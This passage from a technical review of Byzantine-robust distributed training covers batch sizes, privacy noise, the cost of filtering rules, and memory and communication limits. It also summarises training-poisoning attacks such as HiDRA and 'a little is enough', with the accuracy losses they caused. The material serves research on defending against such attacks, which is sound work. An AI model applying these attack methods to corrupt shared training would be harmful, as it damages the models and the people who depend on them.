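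(ε/θ²) × (1 + √(n/r))² × B,

ignoring constants. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, and θ = 0.5, the results are:

| Effective rank (r) | Total batch for filtering |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48B |
| 10 | 7B |
| 100 | 1.6B |
| 10,000 | 0.5B |

Filtering therefore needs a smaller batch than the 8B that the median needs if the effective rank is above about ten. With so few workers, increasing the rank beyond a few thousand brings little further gain.

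An operator could estimate the effective rank from the angles between honest workers' noise vectors. If the noise is spread over many directions, two such vectors are nearly perpendicular. Let p be one divided by the average squared cosine of the angle between two noise vectors. When the vectors have similar lengths, p is close to tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²), and the effective rank lies between √p and p. For example, an average squared cosine of 0.0001 would put the effective rank between 100 and 10,000. This range is wide, but it is enough to show that filtering has an advantage over the median.

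The shape of the noise distribution in each coordinate also matters. Noise is heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If the tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite, B is undefined. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) state in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L0, L1)-Smoothness* that their convergence proof can be extended to noise of this kind, with suitably adjusted step sizes and momentum.

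In language models, the uneven frequency of words is a likely source of extreme values. The parameters that represent a rare word at the input of the network have zero gradient on any worker whose batch does not contain the word. If the word occurs once in 100,000 tokens and each worker processes 10,000, only about one worker in ten has a nonzero gradient for it. The coordinate-wise median is then zero, so the model never learns the word's representation, even with no Byzantine workers. The trimmed mean can also discard the nonzero gradients. With a million tokens per worker, nearly every batch contains the word and the problem largely disappears. This explains part of the gap between the 0.08B that the median needs with Gaussian noise and the 20B needed to cover every kind of noise.

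### Larger batches and momentum

A larger batch reduces gradient noise, but for a fixed amount of computation it also leaves fewer steps. Yang, Shi and Li (2024), in *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, minimized a bound on the squared gradient under this constraint and proved that the best batch size increases with the share of Byzantine workers. It also increases with the two-thirds power of the gradient variance and the cube root of the total computation.

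They tested this by training ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 images. Eight workers used batches of 32 to 1,024 images each. The Byzantine workers used the "a little is enough" attack, which sends the honest workers' mean shifted by a modest number of standard deviations in each coordinate. The table shows the best accuracy for each rule, with the batch size per worker that produced it in brackets.

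| Rule | No Byzantine workers | One of eight | Three of eight | Three of eight, batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 91.1% (32) | 85.7% (512) | 83.5% (1,024) | 38.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.0% (32) | 89.7% (128) | 87.6% (256) | 63.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 92.3% (32) | 89.2% (128) | 83.3% (512) | 33.1% |
| Centred clipping | 92.5% (32) | 88.9% (128) | 87.5% (512) | 72.8% |

Larger batches recovered most of the lost accuracy, but with three Byzantine workers the best results were still 4 to 9 percentage points below those without an attack. Dividing the aggregated vector by its length before each step helped further, raising the geometric median's accuracy to 89.1% with batches of 512. But under a different attack, Krum's accuracy stayed at 10%, the same as random guessing, with batches of both 32 and 512.

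All these workers sent momentum, with β = 0.9, instead of single gradients. If the true gradient changes slowly, momentum reduces the noise variance by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 19 for β = 0.9 and 199 for β = 0.99. In the 100-worker example, β = 0.9 would lower the total batch for the median from 8B to about 0.4B. The gain is smaller when the gradient changes a lot within about ten steps, because the older gradients in the momentum are then out of date.

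These experiments allow a rough check of the batch formula. For the coordinate-wise median with eight workers, the bias is about 0.18 standard deviations with one Byzantine worker and 0.83 with three. If B is 10,000 images, which is within the range that Aach and colleagues measured for a similar network, then with θ = 0.5 and momentum of 0.9 the formula gives about 65 images per worker with one Byzantine worker and 1,450 with three. The best batch sizes in the experiment were 128 and 512. The formula gets the order of magnitude right but overstates how quickly the required batch grows, perhaps because the attack was milder than the worst case and because larger batches left fewer training steps.

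Bolatov and colleagues combine momentum with steps of fixed length. Their bound on the gradient has two noise terms, one from ordinary sampling error and one from the Byzantine workers. Both terms are proportional to the same standard deviation and shrink with the fourth root of the number of steps, so if noise grew with the model, it would also slow training without Byzantine workers.

Their tests included a small language model that predicted Shakespeare's plays one character at a time, trained on 20 workers, three of them Byzantine. Its perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next character, was between 10.1 and 10.7 in nearly all the reported combinations of attack and rule. The versions without fixed-length steps mostly scored between 11 and 12.6. The model had only about 400,000 parameters, so this is hardly evidence about large ones.

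### When a model can fit all the data

A model large enough to fit every honest worker's data perfectly would remove the error floor caused by differences between those workers' datasets, but this advantage has limits.

Fitting the data perfectly removes gradient noise only at the optimum. During training, the ratio of noise to gradient matters, and Aach and colleagues found that this ratio increased as the loss fell. Ruan and colleagues also prove that, without momentum, noisy gradients can keep the squared gradient on the order of κ times the noise variance on some problems, even when the workers share an optimum.

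Large language models are also far from fitting their data perfectly, because a text can usually continue in several ways. In one published scaling law that Schaipp reproduces, the loss approaches 1.82 as the model and the dataset grow to infinity. Such estimates are uncertain. Schaipp's own fit to one dataset gave a limit near zero, but he notes that such a low limit conflicts with the unpredictability of language.

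Workers' gradients can differ greatly during training even when one set of parameters fits every worker perfectly. Suppose the loss of each of 90 honest workers depends on a different parameter and is lowest when that parameter is zero. Setting all 90 parameters to zero is then optimal for every worker. Until training reaches that point, each worker's gradient points along its own axis, and the average squared distance between the gradients and their mean is 89 times the squared length of the mean. The breakdown limit is 1/(2 + B²), where B² is this ratio and not the noise scale, so no algorithm can give a useful guarantee if more than one worker in 91 is Byzantine.

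Something similar could happen if a model memorizes facts that only one worker's data contain. The server has no second source to check such a fact against, and adding parameters does not provide one. The server would have one if several workers held copies of the same data, or if one large dataset were shuffled among the workers and each fact occurred in it many times.

### Privacy noise grows with the model

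Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single training example from a worker's messages. Changing one example in the dataset can change the probability of any set of messages by at most a factor of eᵖ, plus a small probability δ. A smaller privacy budget p means stronger protection.

To achieve this, each worker clips the gradient of every example to a length of at most C, averages a batch of b examples, and adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate. Changing one example moves the average by at most 2C/b, and the noise has to be large enough to hide that. Its standard deviation per coordinate is about

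s = (2C/(bp)) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

This noise has variance s² in each of the d coordinates, so its total variance, ds², grows with the model. Clipping keeps the true gradient no longer than C, however large the model is, so the assumptions of the √d argument hold.

Guerraoui and colleagues use a refined formula that gives less noise because an outsider does not know which examples a worker drew. With 60,000 training examples, p = 0.2, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a batch of 1,000, the noise has length 0.83C for a network with 79,510 parameters. For a billion parameters it would be 93C, at least 93 times as long as the true gradient.

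Their relaxed variance-to-norm condition, which applies only where the gradient is longer than a threshold η, can hold only if

η² ≥ 4κ²C²d × ln(1.25b/(mδ)) / (bm(eᵖ − 1)),

where m is the number of training examples and κ is the constant of the variance-to-norm condition. For fixed b and m, the threshold grows with √d.

For minimum-diameter averaging with three Byzantine workers among 15, κ² is 0.5. If η may be at most half the clipping length C, with p = 0.2 and 60,000 training examples, each worker needs a batch of at least about 310 for the small network. For a billion parameters, the product of batch size and dataset size has to be about 12,600 times as large. Increasing both by a factor of 112 would be enough, giving 6.7 million examples and batches of 35,000 per worker.

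Privacy noise slows training even when all workers are honest, but its effect then averages out over many steps. With Byzantine workers, the bound of Guerraoui and colleagues has an error floor from this noise that more steps do not remove. Worker momentum could also average out some of the privacy noise, since the noise is drawn afresh at each step. But each step reveals a little more about the data, so training longer weakens the overall privacy guarantee.

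They trained a network with 79,510 parameters on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, using 15 workers, three or six of them Byzantine. Across 2,295 runs, they varied the batch size, privacy budget, attack and aggregation rule. On the clothing pictures, the network reached 84–85% accuracy with neither privacy noise nor attacks, and close to 80% with privacy noise alone for most batch sizes. With both noise and attacks, workers needed batches of at least 1,000 to match the accuracy of batches of about 50 without Byzantine workers, except under the weakest threats. With six Byzantine workers, the strictest privacy budget and the stronger attack, accuracy stayed well below 60% even with batches of 1,500.

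Training sometimes reached reasonable accuracy even when the relaxed condition did not hold, so the batch sizes it implies may be larger than necessary. All the runs used a network of the same size, so they do not show how the twentyfold increase in batch size would change for a larger model. The formula does show how the noise itself grows. With the same batch, dataset and privacy budget, a model with 100 times as many parameters has a privacy noise vector ten times as long.

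## The computing cost of strong rules

When gradient noise is spread over many directions, filtering needs a smaller batch than the median but far more computation. In each round, the server must find the direction in which the workers' vectors spread most. The textbook method is to build the d-by-d covariance matrix and compute its leading eigenvector, which gives that direction, and the matching eigenvalue, which gives the variance along it. This takes about d³ operations, compared with roughly nd for the coordinate-wise median.

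Choudhary and colleagues estimate that one such computation takes about 150 seconds on a single processor core when d is 10,000. At the same speed, it would take nearly five years for a million parameters and nearly five billion years for a billion. The filter may also have to repeat the computation for every vector it removes.

### Filtering in blocks of 1,000 parameters

Zhu and colleagues avoided this computation by dividing each layer of the network into blocks of 1,000 parameters and filtering every block separately. A model with a billion parameters has a million blocks. Each takes about 1,000³ operations, so one round takes about 10¹⁵ operations instead of 10²⁷. In their tests with 100 workers, 20 of them malicious, block-wise filtering did well under every attack, while each of the older rules failed under at least one. No-Regret, another strong rule, lowers the weights of suspicious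 vectors in smaller steps than filtering does and is even slower. It did equally well when applied block by block.

However, an attacker can now bias every block by as much as the filter allows. If the bias in each of c blocks has length a, the squared lengths add up to ca², so the total bias has length a√c. With a million blocks, that is 1,000 times the bias of one block. Since the number of blocks is d/1,000, the total grows with √d again. Zhu and colleagues had noted a similar penalty, a factor of √K in the data required for K groups of parameters.

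Larger blocks reduce the penalty but take longer. For a network with about 260,000 parameters, *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* reports about 35 seconds per training step with blocks of 1,000 and 263 seconds with blocks of 5,000.

How much the blocks matter depends on the number of workers, because filtering whole vectors also has a bias that grows with √d when there are few of them. Suppose the noise has variance σ² in every direction and the threshold in each block matches the honest spread there. Applying the earlier estimate of the observed spread to blocks of m parameters gives a total bias of about

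σ√ε × (√(d/m) + √(d/n)),

ignoring constants. For whole vectors, the first term in the brackets is 1 instead of √(d/m). The table gives the results for a billion parameters, blocks of 1,000 and a Byzantine share of one tenth.

| Workers (n) | Filtering whole vectors | Filtering in blocks | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000σ | 1,300σ | 4,400σ |
| 10,000 | 100σ | 420σ | 4,400σ |
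| 10⁶ | 10σ | 330σ | 4,400σ |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.4σ | 320σ | 4,400σ |

With 100 workers, the blocks increase the bias by only about 30%. The increase becomes serious once there are more workers than parameters in a block. Uneven noise can also make it larger, but with well-chosen thresholds the bias grows by at most a factor of about √(n − 1), or ten for 100 workers. This limit holds because the largest variances in the blocks cannot add up to more than the total variance, and the direction with the largest variance accounts for at least 1/(n − 1) of that total.

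### The HiDRA attack

Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack, HiDRA, to exploit block-wise filtering. They proved that it can cause a bias of order √(εd) times the widest spread, so the bias can grow as it does under weak rules.

The test used 100 workers, 20 of them corrupted, all with data from the same distribution. The models were small image classifiers, and the server filtered their gradients in blocks of 1,000 coordinates. When the attacker could see every honest gradient, accuracy on MNIST fell from 94% to 7%. In a second version, the attacker saw only the gradients that the corrupted workers would have computed if they were honest. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

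| Dataset | Parameters | Attacker sees all gradients | Attacker sees only its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 320,000 | 87 | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 320,000 | 70 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 62 | 26 |

Earlier attacks reduced accuracy by less than five points in the same setting. With only five corrupted workers, HiDRA still reduced accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by more than 70 points. The researchers also measured the bias for increasing numbers of parameters (d), and it grew with √d almost exactly as their formula predicted.

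The size of the bias depended partly on how they set the filter. Following Zhu and colleagues, they used one threshold for all blocks, about 4.5 times the estimated variance of the noisiest block. This left the attacker more room than necessary in the less noisy blocks. Choudhary and colleagues argue that separate thresholds would not stop the attack, because each would still have to exceed the honest variance in its block. Separate thresholds would still reduce the total bias if a few blocks contained most of the noise.

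Even an attack that fails can slow the server down. Against an older attack designed for the trimmed mean, the filter removed every corrupted vector, but only one at a time, computing a new eigenvector for each. Training became so slow that the researchers stopped it after 20 steps.

### Whether the bottleneck is fundamental

Choudhary and colleagues call the computing bottleneck fundamental to all strong rules. They construct a family of inputs for which the output of any strong rule can be used to compute the approximate direction of greatest spread, with extra work that grows only in proportion to the size of the input. A fast strong rule would therefore also give a fast way to find that direction for these inputs.

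This makes strong rules slow only if finding the direction is slow. The paper says the best-known algorithms take about d³ operations, but its footnotes mention approximate methods that take about n²d. Its conclusion also limits the claim to deterministic rules meant to work for every distribution.

When there are far fewer workers than parameters, the server can find the widest direction without the d-by-d matrix. That direction is a weighted combination of the workers' deviations from their average, so the server only has to find n weights, one for each worker. With two workers, for example, the vectors differ only along the line that joins them, so that line is the widest direction however many parameters there are.

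To do this, the server subtracts the average from every vector and writes the results as the rows of an n-by-d matrix X. The n-by-n table XXᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of rows. If u is an eigenvector of this table with eigenvalue λ, then

XXᵀu = λu, and therefore XᵀX(Xᵀu) = λ(Xᵀu).

The covariance matrix is XᵀX divided by n, so Xᵀu is one of its eigenvectors. The eigenvector with the largest λ is the direction of greatest variance. The identity is exact, so apart from rounding, the server gets the same direction as it would from the full matrix.

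The filter does not even need to write out this direction. If u has length 1, the score of worker i, its squared distance from the average along the widest direction, is simply λuᵢ². Suppose three workers' vectors, after subtracting the average, are (2, 0, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 0, 0). Their inner products are:

| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
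| Worker 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Worker 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The largest eigenvalue is 6, and its eigenvector is (2, −1, −1)/√6. The scores are therefore 4, 1 and 1, the squares of the first coordinates. Adding a billion more zeros to each vector would not change the table.

After removing a worker, the server deletes one row and one column and adjusts the table for the new average. It needs the full gradients again only for the final average. With 100 workers and a billion parameters, filling the table takes about 5 × 10¹² multiplications, and the remaining work is tiny by comparison. The server can also use the table to compute all the distances Krum needs, because the squared distance between two vectors is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their inner product.

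This shortcut removes the d³ computation when training uses tens to thousands of workers. But keeping the bias from growing with d still requires more workers than parameters, and with that many workers the n-by-n table would be larger than the d-by-d matrix.

### Nearly linear time in theory

Statisticians had already found faster methods for large n. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, 2018) gave a strong rule whose running time grows almost in proportion to nd for a fixed Byzantine share ε. The running time also grows with 1/ε⁶, which is a factor of a million when a tenth of the vectors are corrupted. The method relies on specialised solvers for semidefinite programs, a class of optimization problems over matrices, and these solvers are not yet practical at this scale.

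Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) removed the factor of 1/ε⁶ in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. They point out that a single filtering step can already run in time roughly proportional to nd, for example by using power iteration. This method starts from a random direction and repeatedly multiplies it by X and then by Xᵀ, which turns it towards the widest direction without building the covariance matrix. But an ordinary filter examines only one direction at a time, so it may need up to d steps if an attacker places outliers in many perpendicular directions.

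Their rule scores each vector in all directions at once. The weight of a direction increases exponentially with the variance along it, so every direction with suspiciously large variance contributes to the score. One parameter controls how sharply the weights increase. When it is zero, the score depends only on a vector's distance from the average, and as it goes to infinity, only on the direction with the largest variance. Intermediate values worked best in their experiments, which went up to 8,192 dimensions. With a spectral norm of 1, the error is of order √ε + √(d/n), ignoring logarithms, where the second term is the usual sampling error.

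Diakonikolas and Kane report that another group independently reached the same running time. Zhu and colleagues also mention such methods, but list as an open question whether a simple, practical rule can achieve both linear running time and the best possible error.

Another way to save time is to summarise the vectors before looking for the widest direction. *Spectral Sentinel* (2025) replaces the n-by-d matrix X with a smaller one of k rows, in about ndk operations. The error in XᵀX is at most the sum of all squared entries of X divided by k. If the noise is evenly spread and n is much smaller than d, this limit is below the largest eigenvalue only when k exceeds n, so the replacement would save nothing. The method is more useful when most of the noise lies in a few directions.

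### RandEigen

De Zhang Lee, Aashish Kolluri and colleagues introduced RandEigen in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*. They call it the first strong rule with nearly linear running time, although Dong and colleagues had proved such a result six years earlier. RandEigen is simpler, however, and does not need to know the honest variance in advance. It changes the ordinary filter in three ways:

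1. The server multiplies every vector by a random matrix, which compresses it from d numbers to about 100 times the natural logarithm of d. For a billion parameters, that is about 2,100 numbers. Such a random projection usually preserves the distances between vectors to within about 10%.
2. The server finds the widest direction of the compressed vectors by power iteration, then removes vectors at random much as in ordinary filtering.
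3. Instead of comparing the variance with a threshold, the server stops when the largest eigenvalue changes by less than one part in 100,000 between rounds. It also stops after 2εn rounds, or when no more than a share 1 − 5ε of the vectors remains.

The server then averages the original, uncompressed vectors of the workers that are left.

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) also uses a rule without a preset threshold. The rule lowers the weights of outlying vectors in repeated rounds until the total weight falls below n − 2f. It then returns the weighted average from the round whose largest variance in any direction was smallest. The server only needs an upper limit on the number of Byzantine workers.

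Lee and colleagues compared RandEigen with filtering in blocks of 1,000. They trained image classifiers with about 260,000 parameters on 100 workers, and fine-tuned BERT, a 134-million-parameter language model, on 20 workers to classify opinions as positive or negative. In the attacks, 20% of the workers were malicious.

| | RandEigen | Block-wise filtering | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per step, MNIST, no attack | 2.5 | 37.7 | under 0.01 |
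| Accuracy, MNIST, no attack | 94.5% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy, MNIST, HiDRA | 93.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST, HiDRA | 76.8% | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| Accuracy, BERT, no attack | 92.5% | 92.9% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy, BERT, HiDRA | 92.7% | 43.7% | 44.8% |

RandEigen was about 15 times as fast as block-wise filtering on MNIST and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy when there was no attack, but it took at least 250 times as long as plain averaging. On BERT it took 1.6 to 1.8 seconds per step. The paper's times for block-wise filtering on BERT are not a reliable comparison, because several match the MNIST times to a hundredth of a second even though BERT has about 500 times as many parameters.

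Lee and colleagues did not test RandEigen against an attack designed around its own stopping rule, so the accuracy results don't show how well it would resist one. They explain that HiDRA is closely fitted to the fixed threshold of the older filters, which RandEigen does not have. RandEigen also removes the blocks, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes. With 100 workers and evenly spread noise, the estimate above suggests that removing the blocks alone would reduce the bias by only about a quarter, so the new stopping rule may account for much of the improvement.

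The proven guarantee is weak. It covers Byzantine shares of up to one twelfth, and limits the expected bias to

√20 × (2/ε + 2)

times the standard deviation of the honest vectors in their widest direction. For ε = 0.08, the factor is about 120. It grows as the attackers become fewer, reaching about 900 when one worker in a hundred is Byzantine, whereas the bound for ordinary filtering shrinks with √ε.

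The guarantee also depends on the observed spread of the honest vectors, which is inflated when there are few workers. With 100 workers, eight of them Byzantine, and a billion parameters, the observed standard deviation is about 3,200σ, so the bound is about 390,000σ. The published bound for the coordinate-wise median in the same setting is about 70,000σ. RandEigen may well do better than the median in practice, but its theorem does not establish this for so few workers.

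In these tests, using a random projection to compress BERT's gradients to about 1,900 numbers for each of 20 workers takes more than 90 times as many multiplications as computing all 400 entries of the 20-by-20 table. The projection requires less arithmetic than the table only when there are more than about 2,000 workers.

### Sparse projection for Krum and similar rules

Weak rules can also be slow when there are many workers. Zhu and colleagues left Bulyan out of a test with 1,000 workers because running it with Krum would have taken about 200 hours per round.

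*Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces projected dimensionality reduction (PDR), which speeds up rules that compare workers by distance, such as Krum and the geometric median. PDR compresses each gradient to k numbers with a sparse random matrix. By default, k is 4,096 and seven eighths of the matrix entries are zero. The server runs the robust rule on the compressed vectors to get a weight for each worker, then uses these weights to average the original gradients. It can draw a new random matrix every round, so an attacker cannot tailor vectors to a known matrix.

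The required k depends on the number of workers but not on the number of parameters. Let γ be the largest relative error that the projection may cause in any squared distance. For a run of T rounds with a total failure probability of at most τ, the theorem requires

k ≥ (18/γ²) × (n + 2 ln(2T/τ)).

The bound on the squared bias then increases by a factor of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). For the 50 workers and 100 rounds in the experiments, setting τ = 0.01 and k = 4,096 gives γ = 0.55 and a factor of about 3.5. Reducing γ to 0.1 would lower the factor to 1.2 but require about 126,000 numbers per worker.

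PDR does not turn a weak rule into a strong one, because its bound still depends on the total noise of a gradient. It also does not work with coordinate-wise rules, because the projection mixes the parameters. It cannot apply Bulyan's coordinate-wise second stage either, since it returns a weighted average of whole vectors.

On CIFAR-10, PDR cut Krum's time from about 7.9 to 0.07 seconds per round and Bulyan's from about 8.1 to 0.1. Accuracy usually rose or fell by only a few percentage points, though Bulyan lost about seven points in some tests with 30% malicious workers.

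These speedups probably come more from parallel hardware than from less arithmetic. With 50 workers, PDR's projection takes about 25,600 additions or subtractions per parameter, whereas computing all 1,225 distances directly takes about 1,225 multiplications per parameter. For VGG16, the largest network in the study with 138 million parameters, that is about 1.7 × 10¹¹ multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in well under a second. Zuo and colleagues mention that the projection is a single matrix multiplication, which such processors handle efficiently. The table of inner products is also a single matrix multiplication and causes no projection error.

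### Aggregation compared with the rest of a training step

Larger models take longer to train anyway, so aggregation becomes a bigger problem with size only if its share of the work grows. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, so a step with a million tokens takes about six million operations per parameter, shared among the workers. The following table compares this with the main computation in several aggregation methods, for a model with a billion parameters.

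| Method | Share of the step's arithmetic, 100 workers | Share, 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| Filtering with an n-by-n table | 0.2% | 17% |
| RandEigen's random projection | 7% | 70% |
| One eigenvector of the d-by-d matrix | 170 billion times the whole step | 170 billion times the whole step |

Only the share in the last row grows quickly with model size. The shares for averaging and the n-by-n table do not depend on d, and RandEigen's share grows only with the logarithm of d. These shares depend much more on the number of workers than on d, and a larger batch makes all of them smaller.

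Even if aggregation is a small share of the total arithmetic, it can cause a noticeable delay when one server does all of it. If that server had the computing power of one of the 100 workers, filling the n-by-n table would take about 17% of the time the workers spend computing their gradients, and RandEigen's projection would take about seven times as long as the gradient computation. Several trusted machines can share the work of filling the table. Each computes the inner products over its own share of the parameters, and adding these partial tables gives the exact result.

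## Memory and communication with billions of parameters

A server can compare gradients only after it has received and stored them. One gradient of a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB at 2 bytes per number. A hundred of them take 14 TB, enough to fill 175 graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 GB each. Plain averaging avoids this storage because no machine has to hold more than a running sum.

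### How all-reduce averages gradients

Workers could average their gradients without a server by each sending a full copy to all the others. With 100 workers and 70 billion parameters, each would send 13.9 TB per step. Ring all-reduce needs far less traffic. It arranges the n workers in a circle, cuts every gradient into n pieces and proceeds in two phases:

1. Each worker sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own version of that piece and passes on the sum. After n − 1 rounds, each worker holds the finished sum of one piece.
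2. The finished sums travel around the circle for another n − 1 rounds, until every worker has all of them.

Each round moves 1/n of a gradient, so a worker sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of its gradient in total. This total is 277 GB in this example, and it stays below 280 GB for any number of workers. NVIDIA's communication library uses this method by default in data-parallel training, according to *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025).

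The number of rounds does grow with n, and *The Big Send-off* (2025) explains that ring algorithms become slow when the fixed delay of each message dominates. This delay matters less for large gradients. *NIXT* (2026), which measured the training of a 15-billion-parameter language model, found that the median bandwidth for large messages changed only slightly between 16 and 2,048 GPUs.

Most robust rules cannot work from these sums. For example, 1, 2 and 9 have the same sum as 3, 4 and 5, which is 12, but the first set has a median of 2 and the second a median of 4. Krum needs the distances between gradients, which cannot be recovered from their sum either. All-reduce also lets a Byzantine worker falsify honest workers' contributions by altering the running sums that pass through it.

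### Dividing a robust rule among machines

Robust rules can still avoid collecting all the full gradients on one machine if each machine handles one slice of the parameters. With 100 machines, every worker cuts its gradient into 100 slices of 1.4 GB and sends one to each machine. Each machine then has all 100 workers' gradients for the same 700 million parameters. It can compute their coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean exactly as a central server would, and send the result to all the other machines.

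The workers can act as these machines. Each worker then sends 99 slices and later 99 copies of its result, a total of 277 GB, the same as in a ring all-reduce.

| Method (100 workers, 70 billion parameters) | Sent by each worker | Received by the busiest machine | Gradient data on that machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central server | 140 GB | 14 TB | 14 TB |
| Full copies to every worker | 13.9 TB | 13.9 TB | 14 TB |
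| Ring all-reduce | 277 GB | 277 GB | about 140 GB |
| Exchange of slices | 277 GB | 277 GB | about 280 GB |

Over a link that carries 50 GB per second, 277 GB takes about six seconds and 14 TB nearly five minutes.

Distance-based rules need one more exchange. A squared distance is a sum over all parameters, so each machine can compute the part that belongs to its slice. For the vectors (1, 1) and (2, 4), one machine computes 1 and another computes 9, which add up to the squared distance, 10. With 100 workers there are 4,950 distances, or about 20 KB of data per machine. After adding up the parts, every machine can determine which gradient Krum selects and return its slice of that gradient. Filtering can use partial inner products in the same way. The geometric median and centred clipping, which improve an estimate in repeated rounds, need one partial distance per worker in each round.

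A machine that computes medians can process a slice of a few thousand parameters and discard it before starting the next, whereas Krum has to keep all the slices until the distances are complete. Slicing also helps with plain averaging when machines have little memory. *Shard the Gradient, Scale the Model* (2026) tested federated averaging on a cloud service that limits each program's memory, and found that designs that handle whole gradients run out of memory at a few gigabytes.

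### Running a rule separately on each piece

Adding the partial distances from each piece of the gradient gives the same output as applying the rule to the whole gradient. Some systems instead apply the rule to each piece separately, so Krum, for example, may select a different worker for each piece.

Applying an (f, κ)-robust rule to each piece separately does not weaken its guarantee. The squared error in each piece is at most κ times the variance in that piece, and both add up across pieces, so the total squared error is still at most κ times the total variance. For a strong rule, however, using c pieces can loosen the bound by a factor of √c, as with filtering in blocks.

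Even RandEigen can need this kind of splitting, because the random matrix it uses for compression takes so much memory. For a billion parameters and a distortion of about 10%, the matrix has about 2 × 10¹² entries, or 4 TB in 2-byte numbers. The 100 gradients it compresses take only 0.2 TB.

Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) had this problem with a very small model in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*. They ran RandEigen with 30 clients on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and had to divide its large layers into 8 or 16 parts to fit them on an 80 GB GPU. One such layer, the word embedding, has about 26 million parameters. At the same projection setting, its random matrix would take about 176 GB in 4-byte numbers, while the 30 clients' updates would take only 3 GB, so the matrix was probably what exceeded the GPU's memory.

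Splitting the parameters into sixteen parts can make a strong rule's bound up to four times looser. But with only 30 workers and evenly spread noise, filtering in blocks increases bias by less than 1%, by the earlier estimate. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, nobody was trying to damage the model, but some clients trained on text with a hidden statistical watermark, and the server used RandEigen to remove its traces. About half of the clients that RandEigen removed were ordinary ones, yet the final loss was never more than 0.34% higher than with plain averaging.

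A program can avoid storing the whole projection matrix by generating it in strips from a random seed and discarding each strip after use, which saves memory but not arithmetic. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) generates a matrix of 1s and −1s from a shared seed. A fast Fourier transform combined with random sign changes can also replace the dense matrix. *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) used this technique to choose training examples, and could then fit each example's gradients for five layers in GPU memory, which had previously run out beyond two layers. With few workers, the n-by-n table of inner products makes the projection unnecessary.

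### When the workers aggregate for one another

If the workers handle the slices themselves, a Byzantine worker can send a bad gradient and also return a false result for its own slice. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed a protocol against both kinds of cheating. It needs no trusted server, but every worker, or peer, must have access to all the training data. One step works as follows:

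1. A public random seed determines each peer's batch. The peer computes its gradient, cuts it into n slices and publishes a hash of each, a short fingerprint that commits it to those numbers.
2. Each peer receives one slice from everyone and combines the versions by centred clipping. It publishes a hash of the result and then sends the result to all the others.
3. The peers jointly generate a random number that nobody can predict or control, and derive a random direction from it. For each slice, every peer broadcasts how far its own version lies from the result along this direction, after clipping. If the result is correct, these numbers add up to zero.
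4. The random number also selects a few validators. Instead of computing a gradient for the next step, each validator recomputes another peer's gradient and compares it with the published hashes.
5. If a validator reports a mismatch, all peers recompute the disputed gradient. They ban the accused if the report is true and the accuser if it is false.

A peer may also refuse to send data to one neighbour, and the other peers cannot verify that it did. The neighbour can then have that peer removed, but only by leaving as well. Each time this happens, the group loses at least one attacker and at most one honest peer, so a Byzantine minority cannot become a majority this way.

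When n peers train a model with d parameters, each peer's traffic is of order d + n². The d term comes from exchanging slices, and the n² term comes from the hashes and check numbers, so this extra traffic does not grow with the model. With 100 peers, n² is 10,000, which is negligible next to 70 billion parameters.

Bans also improve the long-run guarantee, because a peer that keeps cheating is eventually caught, which limits the damage attackers can do over the whole run. Let e be the gradient length that training should reach. In the bound on the number of steps, the term from ordinary noise grows as 1/e⁴, while the Byzantine term grows only as 1/e², so for a small enough e the attack adds little to the bound. The result assumes that the same peers remain Byzantine throughout.

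Gorbunov and colleagues first trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 16 peers. Without attacks, the stronger of two clipping settings reduced the final accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, and the weaker one made almost no difference. In the runs with attacks, seven peers turned malicious after 1,000 steps. With strong clipping and one validator per step, training recovered from every attack except "a little is enough", which required two validators, or an eighth of the computing power. The peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps.

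Robust rules that used a trusted server but did not ban peers failed against most of the attacks. The coordinate-wise median did not converge even without an attack, possibly because each peer processed only eight images per step, which made its gradient very noisy.

The language-model test used ALBERT-large, which has only about 18 million parameters because its layers share weights. The researchers chose it because its gradients take little bandwidth to send. With 16 machines and no attack, the final loss was at most 1.3% higher than with ordinary all-reduce. When seven machines attacked, the loss sometimes jumped, but it returned to its earlier level much faster than it would have if training had restarted from scratch. The robust aggregation itself added less than 4% to the time per step. The method also worked with 64 machines, 31 of them malicious, in one run for each of two attacks.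 The ALBERT tests left out the subtler attacks, such as "a little is enough", because the attackers would have needed an extra all-reduce at every step to coordinate.

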